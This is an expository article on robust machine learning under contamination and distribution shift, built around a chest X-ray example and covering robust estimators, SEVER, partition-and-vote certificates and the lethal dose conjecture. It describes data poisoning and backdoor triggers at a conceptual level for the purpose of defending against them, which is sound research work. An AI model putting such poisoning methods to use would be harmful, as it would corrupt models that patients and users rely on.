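# Robust machine learning under distribution shift and data contamination: the defences and how they are tested

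## Contaminated training data, shifted test data and how robustness is scored

Robust machine learning is the study of how to build models that stay reliable when their data differ from what their designers assumed. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters so that the function gives good answers on a set of examples. People then trust the model on new cases because they expect them to resemble the training examples. Some training examples, however, may be wrong, through carelessness or because somebody planted them, which researchers call contamination. The cases the model is used on may also differ from the training examples, which is called distribution shift. Remedies include proving mathematical bounds on the harm that bad examples can do, searching datasets for planted examples, training against imagined shifts,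 collecting broader data, and monitoring the model in use.

Statisticians studied contamination long before neural networks existed. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the word "robustness" to George Box, who seems to have introduced it in 1953 for procedures that still work under departures from ideal assumptions. Work on shift owes much to separate research on decisions under uncertainty, which also has roots in the 1950s. The two lines of research use different mathematics and, to some extent, lead to opposite recommendations.

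### The three distributions

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. It has 10,000 past images, and a program has labelled each one "pneumonia" or "healthy" based on the radiologist's written report. Some labels are wrong because the program mishandled phrases like "no sign of pneumonia". A year later, a second hospital with different scanners and older patients installs the model trained on these images.

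Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. A distribution gives the probability of each possible pair $(x, y)$, and the story contains three of them. The clean source $P$ describes the pairs that the first hospital would produce if every label were right. The training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ describes what it does produce, wrong labels included. The distribution in use, $P_{\text{test}}$, belongs to the second hospital. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, lay these out as a chain, which in the present notation runs:

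$$P \xrightarrow{\text{contamination}} P_{\text{train}} \xrightarrow{\text{sampling}} \text{training set} \xrightarrow{\text{shift}} P_{\text{test}}$$

A model can do badly on test data because $P_{\text{train}}$ differs from $P$, because $P_{\text{test}}$ differs from $P$, or because the model has fitted chance patterns in a finite training set (overfitting). Collecting more data from $P_{\text{train}}$ reduces overfitting but doesn't change either distribution. For example, if 5% of the labels in $P_{\text{train}}$ are wrong, about 5% will still be wrong in a training set of ten million images.

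Shift is the difference between $P_{\text{test}}$ and the clean source distribution, not between $P_{\text{test}}$ and the contaminated training data. Correcting every label from the first hospital would therefore leave the shift unchanged, because the second hospital would still use different scanners.

The example is close to tests that researchers run. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) uses CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford, as the home data and ChestX-ray14, from a different institution, as the shifted data. The two differ in equipment and patient population, and nobody knows whether they also differ in clinical behaviour. When a model moves between real hospitals, the shift usually mixes known and uncertain differences in this way.

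### How training data go bad

Random label errors are the mildest kind of contamination. Nobody chose which images to mislabel, so with plenty of data the correct labels tend to outweigh the wrong ones. Errors that follow a pattern, such as those from a program that misreads one doctor's style, are worse because the model can learn the pattern. Outliers are examples far from anything that $P$ would produce, such as a knee image filed among chest images or a blank exposure. Even one outlier can greatly change a mean. If 100 measurements all equal 10 and one is replaced with 10,000, the mean rises to 109.9, while the median stays at 10.

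The other kinds are deliberate and are called poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker plants training examples to make the model fail on a chosen input, such as one patient's scans, while leaving accuracy elsewhere mostly unchanged. A backdoor is more general because it can affect any image that contains a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger, perhaps a small mark in the corner, to some training images and labels them all "healthy". The trained model then treats the mark as evidence of health. It behaves normally on images without the mark, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

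The standard mathematical description of bad data comes from Peter Huber. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, the reprint of a paper from 1964, studied how to estimate the centre of a contaminated normal distribution and arrived at estimators that lie between the mean and the median. His model of the contamination, in general form, is

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

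Each training example is drawn independently, from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the contamination rate. $Q$ can be any distribution. For random label errors, it is $P$ with the labels flipped, and for the backdoor, it consists of marked images labelled "healthy". With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 10,000 images, about 500 come from $Q$.

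Huber's adversary must choose $Q$ before the sample exists, and he can add bad examples but cannot choose good ones to remove. The strong contamination model, which Li and colleagues use, lifts both limits. First, $N$ clean examples are drawn from $P$. Then the adversary looks at all of them, picks a share $\varepsilon$ (less than one half), and replaces those with whatever he likes.

Suppose 300 of the hospital's 10,000 images show children with pneumonia. Under Huber's model at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 95% of the children's images survive. Under the strong model, the adversary can replace all 300 and another 200 images elsewhere in the dataset, and no training method can recover what the data no longer contain. A guarantee that holds against the strong adversary also holds against the weaker one, but it may be far too pessimistic for a dataset whose only fault is an unreliable report-reading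 program.

Neither model suits a fault that changes every example slightly, such as rounding or a miscalibrated scanner, because the share of altered examples is then 100%. Theorists handle such cases, as Blanchet and colleagues describe, by limiting the average distance that examples move instead of the number that move.

### How the data in use differ

The joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways:

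$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the image, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of images within each class. The named kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls it common in medical imaging and attributes it to differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. This shift can reduce accuracy even though the right answer for every image is unchanged, because a trained model only approximates $P(y \mid x)$, and the approximation is best where training images were plentiful. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, state that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation that the training data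 lack.

Class frequencies can change too. In prevalence shift, also known as label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays: there is more pneumonia about, but pneumonia looks as it always did. The right answer for a given image then does change. Take an ambiguous shadow that appears on 70% of pneumonia images and 30% of healthy ones. At the first hospital, where 30% of the X-rayed patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability

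$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = 50\%$$

At a hospital where half of the patients have the disease, the same calculation gives 70%. A model with perfect probabilities at the first hospital will therefore underestimate the risk at the second. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define prevalence shift with $P(y \mid x)$ held fixed, but the shadow example shows that $P(y \mid x)$ changes with prevalence. Their method still relies on the usual assumption that $P(x \mid y)$ is fixed, since it rebalances the classes and then checks whether the images match.

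Castro and colleagues suggest deciding whether to worry about prevalence shift by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. It would not have changed a diagnosis that a laboratory confirmed. In that case the disease causes the image, so the disease can become more common while its appearance stays the same. Editing the image would have changed an outline that a radiologist drew on the scan, so in that case the image causes the label. Labels from written reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have read the blood tests as well as the X-ray.

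A third kind of shift changes the proportions of groups, which are subsets of the data that can be scored separately. Suppose the model is right on 82% of images from fixed scanners and 62% of images from portable bedside machines. If portables supply 10% of the images at the first hospital, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 62 = 80%. If they supply 35% at the second, it is 0.65 × 82 + 0.35 × 62 = 75%. Overall accuracy is lower at the second hospital because the mixture changed, even though accuracy on each group stayed the same.

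The hardest case is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation of label to input. Prevalence shift changes it in a predictable way that one can correct given the new class frequencies. Other changes cannot be corrected this way. Two hospitals may label the same image differently because they use different grading scales, or because senior radiologists label the images at one and trainees at the other. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed; part of the data may have to be relabelled. A similar problem arises when a disease appears differently in the anatomy of a new population.

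Researchers do not use the names for types of distribution shift uniformly. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, classifies the arrival of a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift, though it could plausibly also change class frequencies and the relation between input and label. It is safer to identify which factor changed than to rely on the name.

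### What shows without labels

Images at the second hospital arrive without labels, as Castro and colleagues stress, so accuracy there is hard or impossible to measure. Everything computable from unlabelled images, including the model's own outputs, depends only on $P(x)$, so a shift that leaves $P(x)$ unchanged cannot be detected from them. For example, if the second hospital has the same patients and scanners but a stricter definition of pneumonia, the images will not show the difference.

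Changes in inputs, class frequencies and group proportions normally alter $P(x)$, but they show up in different measurements. Roschewitz and colleagues created shifts of known type by resampling X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, then compared two detectors. One tested for changes in the distribution of the model's outputs, and the other for changes in image features, the numerical summaries that a neural network computes from each image.

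Output monitoring detected shifts in disease prevalence better than feature-based monitoring did, as expected, since more disease means more positive predictions. But it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of X-rays from women. Detectors using features from networks trained without labels detected 85% of these changes on average with 250 test images, and all of them with 1,000. For scanner changes in mammography, with 250 exams, output monitoring detected 25% and most feature-based detectors detected at least 80%.

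A change in a model's outputs is not enough to identify its cause, because a new scanner can push them in the same direction as a rise in disease. A detectable shift is also not necessarily harmful.

### Undoing and hedging

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training set, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

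$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Blanchet and colleagues explain the two departures from this by the order of events. Contamination happens before anyone chooses the model. The adversary has already moved, the data still carry information about the clean source, and the learner can try to undo the damage. That gives a min-min problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \min_{D \in \mathcal{R}} \ \mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

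$\mathcal{R}$ is a set of distributions that the data might have had before the contamination, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over distribution $D$. The learner is an optimist, who searches for the version of the data on which a model fits best. Shift happens after the choice. The learner must commit first, without knowing which world will turn up, and so hedges. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the min-max version:

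$$\min_\theta \ \max_{D \in \mathcal{B}} \ \mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Now $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of distributions near the training data, and the learner prepares for the worst of them.

Suppose that, at the current parameters, nine of ten training images have loss 0.2 and the tenth has loss 3. Ordinary training averages these to get 0.48. An optimistic objective that discards the image with the highest loss gives 0.2. A pessimistic objective that doubles the weight of that image, and reduces the weights of the others to compensate, gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.76. Training on the optimistic objective therefore ignores the tenth image, while training on the pessimistic one gives it the most weight.

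If the tenth image has a wrong label, the optimist is right to discard it, and the pessimist fits the model to an error. If it is a correctly labelled image of a child in a dataset of adults, the optimist discards the patient who most needed attention. The loss alone does not distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues observe that one well-known form of DRO puts all its weight on the worst-fitted share of the data, and in that sense is the opposite of robust estimation. A defence that handles one fault can therefore make the other worse.

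### The scores

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on untampered test data from the source distribution. If the model is right on 800 of 1,000 properly labelled X-rays from the first hospital, its clean accuracy is 80%.

*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester stamps the trigger on 200 pneumonia images and the model calls 180 of them healthy, the rate is 90%. If the model already missed 40 of the 200 without the trigger, the attack caused at most about 140 of the 180 errors. Healthy images do not belong in the count, since "healthy" is the correct answer for them. The rate also depends on the attacker. A low rate against an attacker who does not know about the defence is weak evidence about an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

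*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the scanner example, that group is the portable machines, and worst-group accuracy is 62% at both hospitals even though the average falls from 80% to 75%. The measure is noisy when groups are small. In a group of 50, 31 correct answers give 62%, and three more lucky guesses raise it to 68%.

A *certificate* is a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are altered. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the model is both right and certified. If 620 of 1,000 test images qualify for up to 10 altered examples, certified accuracy at 10 is 62%. With 10,000 training images, 10 alterations are a contamination rate of 0.1%, well below the 5% in the running example. Blanchet and colleagues instead use "certificate" to mean an upper bound on a model's expected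 loss.

*Effective robustness* needs more explanation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a pair of models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% under shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy under shift, yet it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Raw accuracy under shift mixes up being robust with being good in general. So they fit a baseline: plot many ordinary models, clean accuracy against accuracy under shift, and draw the trend. Their definition is

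$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under shift, and $\beta$ is the value that the trend predicts. If the X-ray model has clean accuracy 80%, the trend predicts 68% under shift, and the second hospital observes 75%, effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points.

The trend is a straight line only after each accuracy $p$ is converted to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 100%. If that line has slope one and passes through the X-ray model's 80% clean accuracy and 68% accuracy under shift, a model with 90% clean accuracy should reach about 83% under shift. If it reached only 76%, like the second of the pair, its effective robustness would be about minus 7 percentage points.

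A change to a model can raise the score $\rho$ by lowering clean accuracy, without improving accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in accuracy under shift between the altered model and the original. On one set of video frames, for example, models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to their inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, while relative robustness, for models of one common design, averaged minus 8.5. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original definition of effective robustness also relies on a single source test set, which is awkward when the models being compared were trained on different collections and no one test set matches them all.

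"Data contamination" can refer to bad training labels, but people who evaluate models also use it for leakage, where test items have got into the training data. This is a fault in the evaluation that makes the score too high. Leakage can happen without literal copying. Castro and colleagues note that teams reuse the same development data through many rounds of work, so information about the test set seeps into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic. Leakage also distorts scores built on clean accuracy, and can make effective robustness look too low. If the X-ray model's clean accuracy should have been 76% instead of 80%, the same trend line predicts 63% under shift instead of 68%, and its effective robustness was 12 points, not 7.

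## The case for provable bounds on the effect of bad training data

A measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Some researchers therefore hold that a defence should come with a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including those not yet invented. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) argues for such proofs on the grounds that current poisoning attacks still succeed in many settings and stronger adaptive ones may follow.

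The budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls. Proofs from robust statistics show that those examples can move an estimate or a model's parameters only so far, provided the clean data are reasonably well behaved. Certificates assume nothing about the clean data and guarantee that no attack within the budget can change a given prediction, but the budget they cover is usually much smaller.

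### The mean and the median under 1% outliers

If an attacker can replace 1% of a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they can move the sample mean as far as they like by making the replacement values extreme enough.

The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so an attacker who can change 1% of the data gains nothing by making values extreme. The most damaging attack takes values from below the median and puts them anywhere above the 51st percentile, which then becomes the new median. For normally distributed data, this shifts the median by 0.025 standard deviations. That bound holds for every attack that changes 1% of the data, and it can be derived without listing the attacks.

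### Why high dimension is hard

An X-ray of 100 by 100 pixels is one point with 10,000 coordinates. The natural extension of the median is to take it pixel by pixel. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, explain why this fails. The estimate can be off by about $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ coordinates, and by Pythagoras those small errors add up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, their own method errs by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $d$ does not appear at all. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, the two come to

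$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times \sqrt{\ln 100} \approx 0.021$$

If the estimated centre is 1 unit off, the estimated distribution gets the probability of some events wrong by 38 percentage points. When the centre is off by only 0.021 units, the largest such error is less than one percentage point.

If the clean mean is zero, an attacker can cause an error of 1 by replacing 1% of the images with the point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Each pixel of a planted image is one standard deviation from its mean, an ordinary deviation. The whole image is at distance $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centre, but clean images are at roughly the same distance, because their 10,000 ordinary deviations add up. Checking single pixels or overall distance therefore doesn't pick out the planted images, which still move the mean by 0.01 in every coordinate, or 1 in total. The pixel-by-pixel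 median does a little worse, with an error of about 1.3.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can also err by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The Tukey median, a many-dimensional median from the 1970s, is provably robust, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in $d$. Huber complained in 1997 that the provable methods of the day could not handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) started from this complaint in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*.

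### The filter

The planted images in the example are suspicious only as a group, because they all deviate in the same direction. Along the diagonal, clean images have variance 1. The planted ones all sit at 100, which raises the variance of the mixture to about 100. This is no accident of the example. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\Delta$ in some direction, those points must lie $\Delta/\varepsilon$ away on average along it, so they add at least about

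$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance there. An attacker cannot move the mean far without inflating the variance in some direction, and standard linear algebra finds the direction of greatest variance quickly. In the 2016 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into a procedure for Gaussian data whose covariance is known to be 1 in every direction:

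1. Remove points that lie impossibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of what remains, and find the direction in which the variance departs most from 1.
3. If the departure is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are clearly more points than a bell curve allows, and remove every point beyond it.
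5. Go back to step 2.

The stopping rule explains the error bound. When the procedure stops, $\Delta^2/\varepsilon$ is at most about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

In the example, a cut at 7 standard deviations along the diagonal removes every planted image and almost no clean ones. A subtler attacker would spread his points over many directions, so the defender would need more rounds. The proof shows that each round brings the set closer to the clean data, and that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Some planted points may remain at the end. If the attacker puts his 1% of points only 2 standard deviations out, they add about 0.04 to the variance and may well pass the test, but they move the mean by only 0.02.

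The bound requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ points, or 100 million images at these values, before logarithmic factors. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian to within $\varepsilon$ takes a sample of the same order even when the data are clean, so most of this requirement is not due to robustness.

Constants matter more in practice than the theory suggests. When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented the filter as written, it often removed no outliers because the thresholds in the proof were too conservative. In the 2017 paper, they tuned the cut-off until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the expected share of bad points. In tests on artificial data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 dimensions, the tuned filter was almost exactly as accurate as the mean of the clean points. The errors of the plain mean, simple pruning and the geometric median grew with the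 dimension.

### Stability, and what happens without the bell curve

Real data are rarely Gaussian, so later work isolates the property of the clean data that the argument depends on, called stability. In the informal definition that Li and colleagues use, a set of points is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if removing any share $\varepsilon$ of them changes the mean by at most $\delta$ and the variance in any direction by at most $\delta^2/\varepsilon$. If the clean points are stable, an efficient algorithm can recover their mean to within a constant times $\delta$, in units of the spread $\sigma$, even after an adversary has replaced a share of them. Recent versions run in nearly linear time and make only a logarithmic number of passes over the data.

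Gaussian samples are stable with $\delta$ around $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which reproduces the earlier bound. Suppose one knows only that the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then a large enough sample is stable, apart from a few points that one can count as outliers, with $\delta$ around $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The error becomes

$$\|\hat\mu - \mu\| = O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

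At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is about $0.1\sigma$, five times the Gaussian figure.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A distribution with bounded variance may have 1% of its points at $10\sigma$, since they add only $0.01 \times 100\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$ to the variance. An attacker can plant the same 1% in data from a distribution that has no points there. The two datasets look identical, but their true means differ by $0.1\sigma$.

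The same ambiguity can cause a filter to remove real people from the data. In the 2017 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues used genetic records of about 1,400 Europeans, which form a recognisable map of Europe when reduced to two dimensions. They added noise points that destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four data points, so the filter treated them as outliers in a mostly Western European dataset. A bound on the error of the mean allows this, because dropping four people hardly moves the mean. The hospital with few X-rays of children could lose them in the same way.

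### From means to models: SEVER

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the filter from estimating a mean to training a model by applying it to gradients. The gradient of a training example is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how the example's loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It shows which way the example pushes the model, and how hard. Ordinary training stops where these pushes average out to about zero. Bad examples can therefore corrupt a model only by shifting the average gradient, and the filter protects that average.

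SEVER first trains a model in the usual way on all the data. It then computes every example's gradient $g_i$ at the fitted parameters, subtracts the average $\bar g$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most. Each example gets an outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the total score exceeds a threshold, SEVER draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and removes the examples at or above it. Then it retrains and repeats until a round removes nothing. An example with half the highest score therefore has a 50% chance of removal in a round that draws a cut-off. When planted examples account for most of the total score, they also account for most of the expected removals, although SEVER removes some clean examples too.

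A more familiar approach is to limit the influence of examples with high loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that this fails against coordinated outliers, which often have lower loss than the real data because the model has already adjusted to fit them before the loss is computed.

The theorem assumes that, at every setting of the parameters, the clean gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER ends at parameters where no small step lowers the true loss at a rate of more than about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, however many parameters the model has. For convex problems such as linear regression, where the loss surface is bowl-shaped, the result is close to the best possible model. The theorem also covers neural networks, but the guarantee is much weaker because their loss surface can be flat even where the model is bad.

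A spam filter trained with SEVER on Enron emails had a test error of 7.4% when 1% of the training data was corrupted, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier-removal methods. That was still more than double the 3% error without corruption. On a drug-design task with 10% corruption, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Corrupted examples designed to get past SEVER would be a harder test.

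A bound on the average loss also does not rule out targeted attacks. An attacker who wants one patient's scan misread needs to change only one prediction, which barely affects the average loss.

### Certificates by partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) bounds the effect of bad training data with an argument that needs almost no mathematics. The method splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part, and takes a vote among the $k$ models. Each training example is in exactly one part, so inserting or deleting one example can change at most one model and therefore at most one vote.

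The argument depends on two conditions. First, the part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself, or an attacker could move clean examples between parts by adding a few items. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder to choose the part. Second, training must be deterministic, so that an untouched part always yields the same model. To ensure this, they sort the examples and fix the random seed for each part.

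Suppose the hospital trains 200 models, and on one X-ray 140 vote "pneumonia" and 60 vote "healthy". Each vote that the attacker turns lowers one count and raises the other, so it cuts the lead of 80 by two. After 40 insertions or deletions the vote is at worst 100 to 100. If ties go to the leader, the answer is still "pneumonia", and it takes a 41st change to flip it. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the leading class $c$, the certificate is

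$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ accounts for ties, which Levine and Feizi break in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order. If "healthy" came first, the certificate would be 39.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting that example and inserting a new one, possibly in another part. The X-ray's bound of 40 changes therefore covers 40 added images but only 20 altered ones.

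The hospital never sees its clean dataset, but it doesn't need to, because the theorem also applies starting from the possibly poisoned one. If the votes of models trained on that data give a certificate of 40, then any dataset within 40 changes would give the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 40 changes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors, assuming the trigger would not cause errors in models trained on clean data. A certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because the clean data could have led to the same wrong diagnosis.

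Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and a German set of 39,209 traffic signs. They also tested a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images. In this variant, every model can learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are split into parts. The table gives the largest budget at which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

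| Data and threat | Parts | Clean accuracy | Certified budget | Budget as share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| Traffic signs, insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 0.01% |
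| CIFAR-10, label changes only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, label changes only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 | 0.78% |

In 2020 these were records, and for insertions and deletions of any kind the authors knew of no earlier certificate at all.

### Certificates since 2020

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* keeps the vote but cuts the data into smaller pieces and uses each piece in several models. Two planted examples may then reach some of the same models, so together they affect fewer models than if there were no overlap. Bagging, a related method, trains the models on random subsets that may overlap, and its bounds hold with high probability, not certainty.

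Other work certifies a single model, since many people do not want an ensemble of hundreds of models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training process itself against an attacker who knows the architecture, the starting parameters, the data and every setting. The paper presents this method as a complement to voting, so a future defence might combine the two.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training. A sound method never certifies a prediction that an attack within the budget could change, and a complete one certifies every prediction that no such attack could change. The vote count is sound but not complete, because it assumes that each inserted example changes a vote, and many would not. Exact certification is likely to need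 a lot of computing time, because mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can become very slow to solve as they grow, and a large network has a great many unknowns.

Some research deals specifically with backdoors, such as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ.

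### What a proof costs

One complaint about partition certificates is that they require a lot of computation. Training takes the smaller share because each example goes into only one model, so the parts are small and quick to train. Training 50 CIFAR-10 models at about a minute and a half each takes 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and they can run in parallel. For MNIST with 3,000 parts, the total is about 13 hours. Prediction takes more computation because every new image has to go through all $k$ models.

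The loss of accuracy is harder to justify. Networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 routinely exceed 90%, while the partitioned ensemble reaches 70% with 50 parts. Accuracy falls further as the number of parts grows. With 1,000 parts, each model learns from about 50 photographs and is right 23% of the time. The vote raises that to 44.5%, so fewer than half the test images are covered at any budget, including zero. But a certificate cannot exceed $k/2$, so large budgets require many parts. The hospital's 200 models would each learn from 50 X-rays, too few for most radiologists to trust the result.

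Defenders of the approach can point to the last row of the table, where the models share features learned from unlabelled images. With the same 1,000-way split, single models are right 76% of the time and the ensemble 89%. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from models that need many examples, and better learners reduce it. This is a good reply where somebody can vouch for the images and doubts only the labels, as with the hospital's report-reading program, but it does not help against an attacker who can add images.

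### Small budgets and the lethal dose conjecture

The other complaint is that the budgets are tiny. Nine insertions among 50,000 photographs is a contamination rate of 0.02%, and the budget falls to four if the attacker alters existing images instead. That leaves little margin for safety, and whether real attackers stay within these limits is an empirical question.

The figure is more pessimistic than it looks, which partly answers the objection. Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a new full set of insertions for each test image. Ten insertions might change the prediction for one photograph of a ship, and a different ten might change it for a photograph of a dog. It doesn't follow that any single set of ten would change the predictions for half the test set.

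The deeper reply is that no defence may be able to do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider one test input at a time. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs in order to get this input right, and let $N$ be the size of the training set. They conjecture that any defence, however clever, can tolerate at most on the order of

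$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples for that input. With 10,000 X-rays, a plain case of pneumonia that a learner could recognise from 50 examples has a lethal dose of around 200. A rare presentation that takes 2,000 examples to learn has a dose of around 5. Ten times as much data would raise both numbers tenfold, but the tolerable *share* would stay near $1/n$.

Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated items, each with an arbitrary label that a learner can learn only by seeing that item. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to have a fair chance of seeing a given item. In a training set of 10,000 examples, each item appears about ten times. If an attacker adds ten copies of one item with the wrong label, the evidence for the two labels is about equal, and no algorithm can tell which is right.

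If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is already close to the best possible design. If each part has about $n$ examples, just enough for a good learner, there are $N/n$ models, and most of them are right. The correct answer's lead in the vote is then proportional to $N/n$, so the certificate matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. Tolerating more poison would require learners that need fewer examples, and the jump from 23% to 76% for single models with shared features is the kind of gain needed.

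*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the conjecture has been rigorously proved only for two special cases, one of which is memorising instances. The constant factor also matters a great deal at this scale. A method ten times better than the one from 2020 would not contradict the conjecture, and it would raise the number of insertions from 9 to 90.

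The same paper argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to reduce overall accuracy. The conjecture considers the poison for each test input separately, but such an attacker has to find one set of planted examples that works against many inputs at once, and that set may not exist. An attacker targeting a single patient doesn't have this problem, so the conjectured limit of $N/n$ still applies.

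## The case for finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

Partition certificates cover every attack within their budget, but on photographs that budget is only a handful of planted examples, and partitioning lowers accuracy. Other researchers try to detect the poison. They argue that a planted example must differ from ordinary data in some way, or it would have no effect on the model. A defender who finds the difference can remove the example or repair the model, and still use an ordinary network trained on nearly all the data.

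The attacker in the hospital example wants a backdoor that makes the network answer "healthy" whenever an X-ray has the mark, even if the image shows many signs of pneumonia. The network must therefore give the mark more weight than those signs. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this makes poisoned images stand out in the network's internal representations even when they look normal. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to stop training from amplifying the signal that the backdoor depends on.

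### Where a defender can step in

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors as sources of poisoned data. A defender can act before, during or after training, and each stage requires access to different things.

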